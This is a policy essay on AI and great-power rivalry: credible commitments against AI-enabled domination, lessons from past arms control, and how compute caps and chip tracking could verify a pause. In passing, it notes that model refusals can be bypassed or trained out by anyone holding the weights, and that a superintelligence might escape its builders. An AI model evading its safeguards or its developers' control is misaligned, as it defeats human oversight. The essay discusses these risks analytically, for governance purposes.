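A state *ties its hands* by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. For example, a president could publicly vow to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face by breaking the vow. A *sunk cost* is one the state pays now, whatever it does later. For example, it might spend heavily on research into making AI models obey a rule against attacking other countries. If it also had to keep funding that research every year, the later payments would be *installment costs*. A *reducible cost* is one the state pays up front and recovers by behaving well. For example, it could place valuable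 AI chips in another country, which would seize them if the state attacked anyone.

Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by using AI against a rival. The table shows what the leader gets if it keeps or breaks its promise not to do so. The payoff structure comes from Patell and Guest's models, but the numbers are invented.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 20: keep / break | Cost of 120: keep / break |
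|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 0 / 80 | 0 / −20 |
| Sunk cost | −20 / 80 | −120 / −20 |
| Installment cost | −20 / 80 | −120 / −20 |
| Reducible cost | 0 / 80 | 0 / −20 |

This leader would gain 100 by breaking its promise, so a cost of 20 never deters it. A cost of 120 deters it only if the leader can avoid or recover that cost by keeping the promise. Sunk and installment costs don't affect the decision, because the leader incurs them either way.

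A sunk cost might still be useful if only a peaceful state would accept it, but Patell and Guest argue that this is unlikely. If the leading state would lose 30 from a war now, a peaceful government would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to avoid it. An aggressive government would accept up to 130, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance to gain 100 later. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a peaceful one would.

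If the penalties for breaking the promise are large, however, both kinds of government would agree to them to avoid war, so the rival would learn nothing about which kind it faced. But it would not need to know, since neither would have a reason to attack.

### When the gains outgrow the penalty

It is hard to find a penalty large enough to deter a leading state from breaking a promise not to use AI against its rivals. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift" problem. A state with a decisive advantage could have so much to gain that today's penalties would seem trivial. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 20% of the economy today would be worth only 2% of it.

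The reputational penalties for breaking a promise may also shrink. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a state that dominated the world might not need their cooperation.

Patell and Guest think reputation would keep some value. A country that could outgrow its rivals peacefully might rather be admired than rule the world as a tyrant. It might also gain little from trampling a rival. If AI had already made the United States rich and safe, trampling a rival might be worth only 10, and a penalty of 20 would be enough to prevent it. But a frightened rival would be unwise to rely on that.

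### When leaders change

A promise can also fail because the government that made it changes. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. An election may bring in a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. An official's past record is limited evidence of how they would use such power, because nobody has ever held it.

Even a small chance of such a change could undermine the promise. Suppose a rival trusts the current American government completely but thinks there is a 5% chance each year that it will turn aggressive. If the rival expects the United States to gain a decisive advantage in two years, the risk is just under 10%, which is low enough for the rival to accept under the assumptions of the earlier example. If it expects this to take three years, the risk is about 14%, and it will attack.

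American chip policy shows how quickly positions on AI can change. Within seven months in 2025, Washington issued and abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, and imposed and lifted its limits on H20 chips. These changes give Beijing little reason to expect an American policy to last, although they mostly relaxed the controls and so are not a sign of growing aggression.

Laws are harder to reverse than presidential decisions but also harder to pass. Regular diplomacy could help by giving a rival fresh evidence of the government's aims, and so could appointing officials with a long record of caution about using force. American leaders would also find it hard to know whether a Chinese promise would last. China has no competitive national elections that could replace the leaders who made the promise, but those leaders face fewer checks if they change their minds.

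### Removing the option to attack

A state could try to make itself unable to attack, instead of ensuring that it would suffer if it did. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI that lacked the skills needed to overpower a rival, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or its AI might have those skills but refuse to use them, even if the president ordered it to. If rivals were sure the guarantee worked, they would not need to worry about how much the United States could gain by attacking or who was in charge.

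Nobody knows how a leading state could guarantee that it will not use AI against its rivals. Users can often get AI models to do things that their developers trained them to refuse, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo that training. Dangerous skills also tend to emerge as a model becomes more generally capable, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. Rivals would need to check the models they knew about and be satisfied that there were no secret ones.

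Even a model that never helped with weapons could make scientific discoveries that engineers later used in weapons. Preventing this might mean giving up a great deal of useful research.

The guarantee would also have to survive when AI systems helped build their successors. Patell and Guest consider a system that would help build a successor only if it carried the same guarantee. But this could increase the danger of losing control, because developers would be making part of the AI's behaviour hard to change and might be unable to correct a mistake. Somebody could also use the same technique to make malicious principles permanent.

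### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest describe several measures that need no major technical breakthrough. They expect that each would not be enough on its own, but think several together might be convincing.

They see diplomacy mainly as a supplement to steps that require more sacrifice. Private assurances are easy to give, but officials who repeat the same aims over many meetings provide some evidence of what they want. Officials can also point to benefits that both countries would share, such as progress against disease. Regular contact would help Washington learn, before its rivals decided to attack, whether they believed its assurances.

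The government could also arrange for developers to add respect for sovereignty to their model specifications, the documents that define how an AI should behave. This is similar to "treaty-following AI", a proposal by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi for AI agents that obey their users but refuse to violate a particular treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the proposal assumes an AI can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. That could be difficult when governments disagree about the law, as Washington and Beijing do over Taiwan. Patell and Guest think a sovereignty clause would have some value as a signal even if it were easy to circumvent, and more value if the government could remove it only through a public process.

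Limits built into AI chips might be harder to evade. One proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, could prevent the chips from running AI with certain dangerous capabilities. Its developers say the technology might take several years to develop. It also would not solve the problem of research that looks harmless but leads to weapons.

Other measures would make it harder for a president to order an attack alone. Presidents have sometimes used limited force without asking Congress first, citing their constitutional powers. The War Powers Resolution then requires them to report within 48 hours and stop within 60 days, but officials argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities" under it. Congress could require consultation before any first strike, but the rule would need to cover AI attacks that might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill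 might not have covered such an attack, because it applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

Patell and Guest also suggest limiting the secrecy around new AI weapons programmes and closing gaps in the oversight of covert action. A president can sometimes tell only eight senior members of Congress about a covert operation. These checks would make a sudden attack harder, but they would not stop one that Congress supported.

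Announcing such rules could backfire by suggesting that AI weapons were close. In the earlier illustration, suppose an announcement halved the chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage but convinced the rival that the United States would certainly gain one. The danger would still be 12.5%. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, since a rule about new weapons is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near.

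### Deposits, shields and kill switches

Patell and Guest discuss three stronger mechanisms for when the danger of preventive war has become severe. They consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today, and far from obvious that it should.

The first is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose by breaking its promise. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Chips would avoid this problem because they could stay abroad indefinitely while American companies used them remotely. The deposit would have to be enormous, though, and an aggressive United States might take it back by force. It would have to seize the chips at the same moment as it attacked its rival, before the holder could destroy them. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing prized historical artefacts,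 because AI would not make these more plentiful.

Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, since rivals would otherwise fear the remaining weapons. They would also have to be very hard to fool, because the United States could fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that disabled itself on entering Chinese airspace would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its own location.

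With automatic degradation, a first strike would trigger damage to the attacker's own assets, such as by cutting power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But with automatic degradation, a false alarm could cripple a country that had done nothing wrong, and a rival might fake one. Letting officials cancel the punishment would prevent such accidents, but an aggressive government could then cancel its own.

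AI could make this problem worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that some commitments may be credible only if people can't intervene, which creates a reason to hand decisions to AI. Rivals could also rush to make commitments that turn out to be incompatible. A government trying to reduce the dangers of AI would have good reason to avoid both.

### Is reassurance a mistake?

Some Americans may object that their country should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would benefit the United States itself by reducing the risk of a terrible war. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. This is a good reply if the rival is afraid, but a greedy rival might conclude that threatening to attack gets results, as in Jervis's deterrence model.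 Patell and Guest accept that the ability to make binding promises could help adversaries demand unreasonable ones. A peaceful state gives up very little by promising not to trample anyone, but locking up a large part of its arsenal could leave it less able to defend itself or its allies.

A promise by the US government not to use AI against rivals would matter even though American companies, not the government, are building advanced AI. The government can buy what they make, and it has already awarded military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It might also become more closely involved with the companies, and rivals may assume that it controls them anyway. Rivals might still want to know what would stop a company from acting alone.

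Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend deterrence by sabotage, claim that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. They write that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. The power shift problem supports their claim when the assurance is only a statement, and so does recent American conduct. *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes overseas raids and threats of "land grabs" in the first year of Trump's second term. A Russian or Chinese official could reasonably see these as a poor record of restraint.

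A rival can decide that waiting is safer than war without completely trusting the leading state. Patell and Guest criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for never considering whether a state could build trust by demonstrating restraint. Deterrence by sabotage also requires some trust, because a state that stops a dangerous project must believe its rivals will then leave it alone.

It is harder to answer Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that even America's allies would have reason to fear a project that might lose control of its AI. Delaney observes that an escaped superintelligence could be as bad for China as American domination. No promise about American intentions can remove this danger. Suppose the rival in the illustration also sees a 30% chance that the United States would lose control of a system that gave it a decisive advantage. Even after the assurances, the total danger would be about 12%,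 and the rival would attack. Better safety research could reassure the rival, provided the rival could see that the research had worked.

### Relying less on trust

Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes to stop their progress. He thinks they trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, so his strategy centres on resilience, including better cybersecurity and preparations for recovering from disasters. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, which would leave neither country able to suddenly dominate the other. If Chinese leaders shared that expectation, they would need much less reassurance. However, he recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry to protect it from attack, which would make it harder for China to check whether the United States was keeping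 a promise.

Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience, and propose developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to protect the United States, but the rule above suggests that a leading state also benefits when its rivals are resilient. If China could limit its loss from trampling to 50 instead of 100, it would accept a danger of 20% instead of 10%. An American government that wanted China to feel safe would therefore have a reason not to undermine Chinese nuclear forces, even if AI made that possible.

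Lonergan and Jensen use "restraint" to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more emphasis on trade. In the CSIS paper, they argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is "not an existential threat", because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. They would therefore rely less on punitive trade measures. Their policy includes no promise about how the United States would use advanced AI, but following it for several years could give the country a reputation for restraint, which would make such a promise easier to believe.

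## When have rival states agreed to limit weapons, and does AI fit the pattern?

A promise of restraint is easier to believe when both sides make it and each can check on the other. Rival states have sometimes agreed to limit weapons, mostly when each could check the other's compliance without gaining information that would help it attack the other. Most uses of AI don't meet that condition. A limit on the largest training runs comes closer, because those runs need huge data centres and scarce chips, but it would restrict civilian AI as much as military AI.

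### Cooperation between enemies

The modern idea of arms control owes much to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), they wrote that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Two enemies who disagree about almost everything may still both want to avoid an unintended war, spend less on weapons and limit the damage if war comes.

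Arms control in this sense could include unspoken understandings, steps that one side took alone, and even increases in certain kinds of weapons, so it did not have to mean disarmament. In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, Schelling described it as extending military strategy towards collaboration with potential enemies. A government could therefore favour it without trusting its rival or ceasing to compete.

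### Why agreements are rare

Rival states seldom agree to limit weapons, which is odd if both sides can gain. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that the world spent $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of its output. They consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look anywhere at any time.

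Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that one side could exploit what it learns, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state keeps an agreement if:

chance of exposure × reward for complying ≥ chance that arming works × gain if it works − cost of arming

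Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose a reward worth 10 if its rival caught it cheating. Secretly building a weapon costs 1, has a 10% chance of working in a given period and would bring a gain of 50 if it worked. The expected gain from cheating, before counting the lost reward, is then 4. A weapon that works also exposes the cheating, so to deter an attempt the rival needs only a 33% chance of detecting one that has not yet worked. If the chance of success rises to 20%, the rival needs an 88% chance of detection.

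Suppose inspections able to catch more than half of all attempts to cheat would also show the rival how to win a war. States could then still limit the slower weapon, but not the faster one. An AI project that could reach a decisive advantage within months would resemble the faster weapon.

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 fit this theory well. They limited large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the shipyards. The same governments failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Factories could quickly switch from civilian to military planes, so inspectors would have had to look closely at a country's industry. British leaders feared that such inspections would reveal how few war supplies they had. The naval treaties held down construction of large warships until the mid-1930s,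 when political changes in Germany and Japan ended them.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Captured recordings show that Saddam Hussein and his officials were worried about the regime's security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had hidden his weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted inspections and avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not threatened the regime's security. That goes too far, since the American government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone, but the case shows that a state can easily mistake a rival's fear of inspections for evidence of cheating.

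The arms races in the study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that fear of inspection has been a problem in some of the largest arms races in history, but not that it caused 40% of the spending.

### Weapons that look like ordinary technology

Aircraft were harder to limit than battleships partly because of their civilian uses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe develop this point in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which covers 24 military technologies. Almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, so they ask how easily an observer can tell the two apart and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the two uses look alike, a state needs closer inspections to catch cheating. Those inspections reveal more secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used.

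| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

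Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone", and space technology moved into it. In the 1960s, satellites did a few specialised jobs and American intelligence could usually tell what each was for, so the superpowers were able to ban nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967. By the late 1970s, satellites had many uses, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, and the Reagan administration told Congress that the necessary inspections would reveal too much.

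A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but could not tell military missiles from space rockets, which used the same boosters and launch pads. The two became easy to tell apart once the Soviets put their missiles in underground silos. Both changes probably helped, and both explanations imply that the prospects for an agreement can improve even if trust does not.

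### Where AI belongs

AI software does badly on both counts. A model that finds faults in a company's code can also find ways into an enemy's network, and nobody can tell from its file size or its data centre which it will be used for. The same models serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, so an inspector with full access to one would learn much more than whether its owner was keeping an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put AI in the dead zone and expect the obstacles to limits on military AI to be insurmountable.

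Their evidence supports this less firmly than their wording suggests, because AI isn't one of the 24 technologies. They left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, partly because states have had little to gain from jointly limiting them. So there is no real historical test of whether rivals would agree to limit a general technology that both use everywhere and also fear.

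The placement also depends on what an agreement would limit. If it banned military AI and allowed civilian AI, inspectors would have to tell the two apart. If it capped the computing power used to train any model, they would only need to measure the size of the training run, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option between the world wars, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check but ruinous to their economies. A cap on frontier training would do much less harm because people could keep using existing models, but they would lose any benefits that newer models might have brought to medicine or the economy.

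Nuclear technology is a closer comparison. Making the material for a bomb takes large plants and a long time, whereas turning that material into a bomb is quick and easy to hide at a military base, so inspectors concentrate on the material. In AI development, training a frontier model most resembles making bomb material, and adapting a finished model for war is more like assembling the bomb.

A cap on large training runs would thus resemble a limit on warships more than one on cyber weapons. Other states could tell a breach from permitted activity by its scale, but their inspectors would still have to enter buildings full of military and commercial secrets. For warships and aircraft, states protected such secrets by relying on spies or by restricting where inspectors could go. Spying alone would not be enough for AI, because a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers.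 The comparison with warships also weakens as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states in the dead zone should limit behaviour instead of technology, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol did by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Such limits could work for AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, which victims would notice. They offer little protection against a loss of control or a decisive strategic advantage, because other states might be unable to respond by the time they saw the forbidden behaviour.

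### Four attempts at control

| Attempt | What it would limit or did limit | How states would check or did check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | All nuclear work that could lead to a bomb | International ownership of mines and plants, with inspections | The Soviet Union refused it, and an arms race followed |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties (1972–2010) | Missile defences, missiles and warheads | Satellites, later with inspections | Large cuts, but the last treaty expired in February 2026 |
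| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | Countries have phased out nearly all of the chemicals |

The Baruch Plan was the most ambitious of the four. The United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to hand control of nuclear energy to an international authority that would own uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed for a time. The Soviet Union also relied on secrecy for protection, and foreign inspectors could have learned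 where its most important factories were.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) studied the plan for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that a frightening invention can win broad support for radical schemes of international control, but that the support may be shallow or cynical, as when people back a proposal because they expect the other side to reject it. They also found that secrecy probably did harm, and that officials improvised more than they followed a grand strategy.

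The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. A state that expects to catch up has little reason to accept rules that preserve its rival's lead. China could see an American proposal to freeze AI as an attempt to preserve America's lead. It has similarly avoided limits on its nuclear forces so far, while they are far smaller than America's.

When the superpowers agreed to limit their missiles, neither was far ahead. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also deeply shaken the leaders of both countries, and the American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* traces the first serious impetus for arms control to it. None of the AI accidents of 2026 shook leaders nearly as much.

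The superpowers had motives for arms control besides shared fear. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that they used it to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by the historian John Maurer, finds that President Nixon's government pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at once when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. An AI agreement might likewise need support from people who want it for different reasons, including some who hope it will hurt the other side.

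The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can limit what inspections reveal. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The two sides settled on much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside.

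Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, writes that arms control treaties arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. But the treaties have not lasted. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and the intermediate-range treaty in 2019, the latter because it accused Russia of cheating. President Biden extended the final treaty, New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, for five years without conditions in 2021. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension, tied to talks on weapons the treaty did not cover, including several new Russian ones. Weapons designers could get ahead of a treaty in a decade, and AI developers could do so much faster.

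The Biological Weapons Convention went wrong because nobody could check whether states were complying. Laboratories use much the same equipment to grow germs for vaccines and for weapons. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian drug organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted inspection rules, but the United States rejected them in 2001, arguing that they would expose government and company secrets without reliably catching violators.

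The United States was willing to sign an unverified treaty partly because it had already given up biological weapons and had nuclear ones to rely on, so it had fairly little to lose if the Soviets cheated. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have much more to lose if a rival cheated on an AI treaty.

Some sceptics think that checking compliance would not be enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington is slow to act when an opponent breaks an agreement because it wants to protect the negotiating process. That is a fair warning about AI, where a few months' delay could matter. But the United States has acted on violations before, when it eventually left the intermediate-range treaty because of Russian breaches.

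The Montreal Protocol has been the most successful of the four and is the least like arms control. Nearly every country has joined. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and could develop substitutes, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A cheat could make some money but not threaten anyone's survival. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for about five years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. The ozone layer could tolerate a five-year delay in catching a cheat, but such a delay would probably be too long for an agreement on superintelligence.

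### Sharing safety technology

States can also make a rival's technology safer without a treaty. In the 1960s, the United States let the Soviet Union know about its permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, because American leaders preferred a Soviet arsenal that no rogue officer could fire.

In the 1990s, however, the United States declined to share its nuclear weapon locks with China. After 2001, it gave Pakistan training and equipment to protect its nuclear weapons but again withheld the locks. American officials worried about revealing how their own warheads worked and about breaking non-proliferation rules, while Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

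Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) traces the differences between these decisions partly to the technology. The early locks were simple enough that the Soviets could build their own once they understood the idea. Sharing the later, more complex systems would have required specialists from both countries to work closely together, which risked revealing secrets about the weapons. Such work needs trust between scientists, which American and Russian laboratories built in the 1990s through years of cooperation on securing Russian nuclear material.

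Rivals can share some AI safety research without working together. A developer can publish a test for deception, and a rival can use it without meeting the people who wrote it. Helping a rival's engineers apply a safety method to their best model would be more like sharing the later nuclear locks, because each side would see how the other trains its systems. And unlike a lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army.

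*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which a lagging state gives up one dangerous technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because the lagging state stops receiving knowledge if it cheats. When being ahead brings large benefits, however, the pact works only for certain sizes of the gap between the two states. Many governments accepted a similar exchange in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, giving up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear energy. Offering China such a pact would conflict with the American policy of holding back China's AI industry.

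### Harder than missiles

Fujimoto and Benz, following an analysis by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, say agreement is harder to reach on AI than on nuclear weapons because companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

AI's digital nature is probably the most serious of these. Under the 1987 treaty, each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, but an AI developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few drives. An agreement would therefore be much better at preventing new models than at eliminating existing ones.

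AI capability is also hard to measure. Inspectors can count missiles, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do, and a model can improve after its training ends. Neutron detectors gave both superpowers a measurement they could accept. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, since researchers cannot yet look inside a model and reach a conclusion that experts everywhere would accept. A cap on computing power avoids this problem only by limiting something inspectors can count instead of the capabilities governments fear.

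Company ownership is less clearly a disadvantage. Chemical companies helped shape the inspection rules of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian firms that play no part in national defence than at military bases. That advantage is shrinking, because defence contractors and armed forces are building frontier models into their own systems. Satellites also became part of military systems before the talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. If AI continues to be integrated in this way, inspections will reveal more military secrets each year, which is a reason to negotiate early.

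### What might make AI easier

Few states can build frontier AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake, and that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. In Gan's model, each country gains enough from a pause to pay for monitoring, if monitoring is cheap enough. But the model includes only the money and staff that monitoring takes, not the danger of revealing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle.

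Concentrated chip production could also help, because it lets governments estimate how many chips exist and where many of them went. No one had a comparable way to count the germs in Soviet laboratories. The many chips already smuggled into China make these estimates less reliable, and China's efforts to build its own supply chain would weaken them further.

The shared danger may matter most. A secret missile threatened only its owner's enemies, whereas a secret superintelligence might also escape its builders' control. In the example above, a gain of 50 from cheating meant the rival needed an 88% chance of detecting the faster weapon. If fear of losing control halved that gain to 25, a 25% chance of detection would be enough, and inspections could stop well short of exposing military secrets. But a government confident that it could control its own system would still value cheating at 50,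 and its rival could not easily tell.

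## Could an AI agreement between rivals be checked, and how long would it hold?

The United States and China could already check much of an agreement to limit the largest AI training runs, because inspectors can count chips and watch known data centres. They would find it much harder to detect small hidden sites, or research that needs only a few chips. A pause would become more fragile over time. If both countries kept adding computing power during it, either could abandon the pause and advance its AI faster in the second year than in the first.

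### Two plans for a pause

A draft treaty by researchers at MIRI would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs. Their main limits are as follows:

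| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training an older model further, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Running a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

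The ban starts slightly below the scale of models near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about three times as much computation as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models, and officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Governments would have 120 days to register their chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China, the founding members of the treaty's governing council, could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year.

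The treaty would also restrict research, because each year developers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of capability. If that trend continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Members would ban research that advances general-purpose AI or makes the treaty harder to check, and would allow only approved methods in the larger permitted runs.

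Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, but with agreed limits and inspectors to report violations. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a later and shorter pause. Its *AI 2040* presents "Plan A", a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They develop AI under joint rules until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause for five years, and restart in 2040.

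Under Plan A, each side declares its computing power, inspectors audit the data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Large numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment during the pause. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Kokotajlo, the pause can continue indefinitely if these systems don't succeed. Kokotajlo expects people will not solve alignment in time.

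The two plans differ on how far AI should advance before development stops. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because anyone who cheated could otherwise use existing models to make rapid progress. Plan A accepts that danger in return for better help with alignment and more of AI's benefits. It also makes research public instead of banning it. Publication would make secret advances less likely, but it could also let anyone learn how to build dangerous AI with fewer chips.

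Neither plan can settle in advance every decision the two governments would face. A forum post also titled *AI 2040* objects that Plan A has no decision procedures and so is only half of a deal. For example, perfect monitoring would not resolve a disagreement between American and Chinese officials about whether a model was safe enough to train. The MIRI draft has a procedure, but its governing council acts by consensus, which gives each country a veto. Because the council approves short-notice inspections, a suspected cheat might be able to block an inspection of its own sites.

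The philosopher William MacAskill suggested a looser arrangement in 2026. Governments would commit now to hold an international convention once AI reached a threshold suggesting that an intelligence explosion was near, and would negotiate the rules there. This would require less of governments today, but their delegates would be negotiating when a delay could do the most harm, and they could use monitoring equipment that takes years to develop only if someone had already built it.

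### Checking the chips a state declares

Both detailed plans focus on computing power, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computation used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

Each state would start by declaring where its chips are. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips against the declaration and install cameras to check that none were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. Inspectors would need fewer visits if chips reported their own location, but such chips need more development.

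Inspectors would also have to track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this feasible today because few companies make the essential parts, as they explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the kind of processor that most AI developers use). If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories. Chinese-made chips would be harder to track, since foreign inspectors would need access to factories that Beijing regards as vital to its security.

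Inspectors would next need to find out what the declared chips are doing. The agreement would allow a data centre to serve customers but might ban a secret training run in the same building. Measuring electricity use and the traffic between chips can help inspectors tell the two apart. They could also require the operator to log its work, then rerun a random sample of the logged tasks and compare the results. If 1% of the log entries were false, rerunning 300 of them would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the log covered everything the chips did.

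Tools that could check compliance without exposing an operator's secrets are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that security features inside chips that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of Plan A, gives a figure of one to two years for developing the plan's verification technology. As a cruder fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest switching off any data centre whose work inspectors can't verify. That would be effective, but a government would be reluctant to switch off computers that its hospitals and banks relied on.

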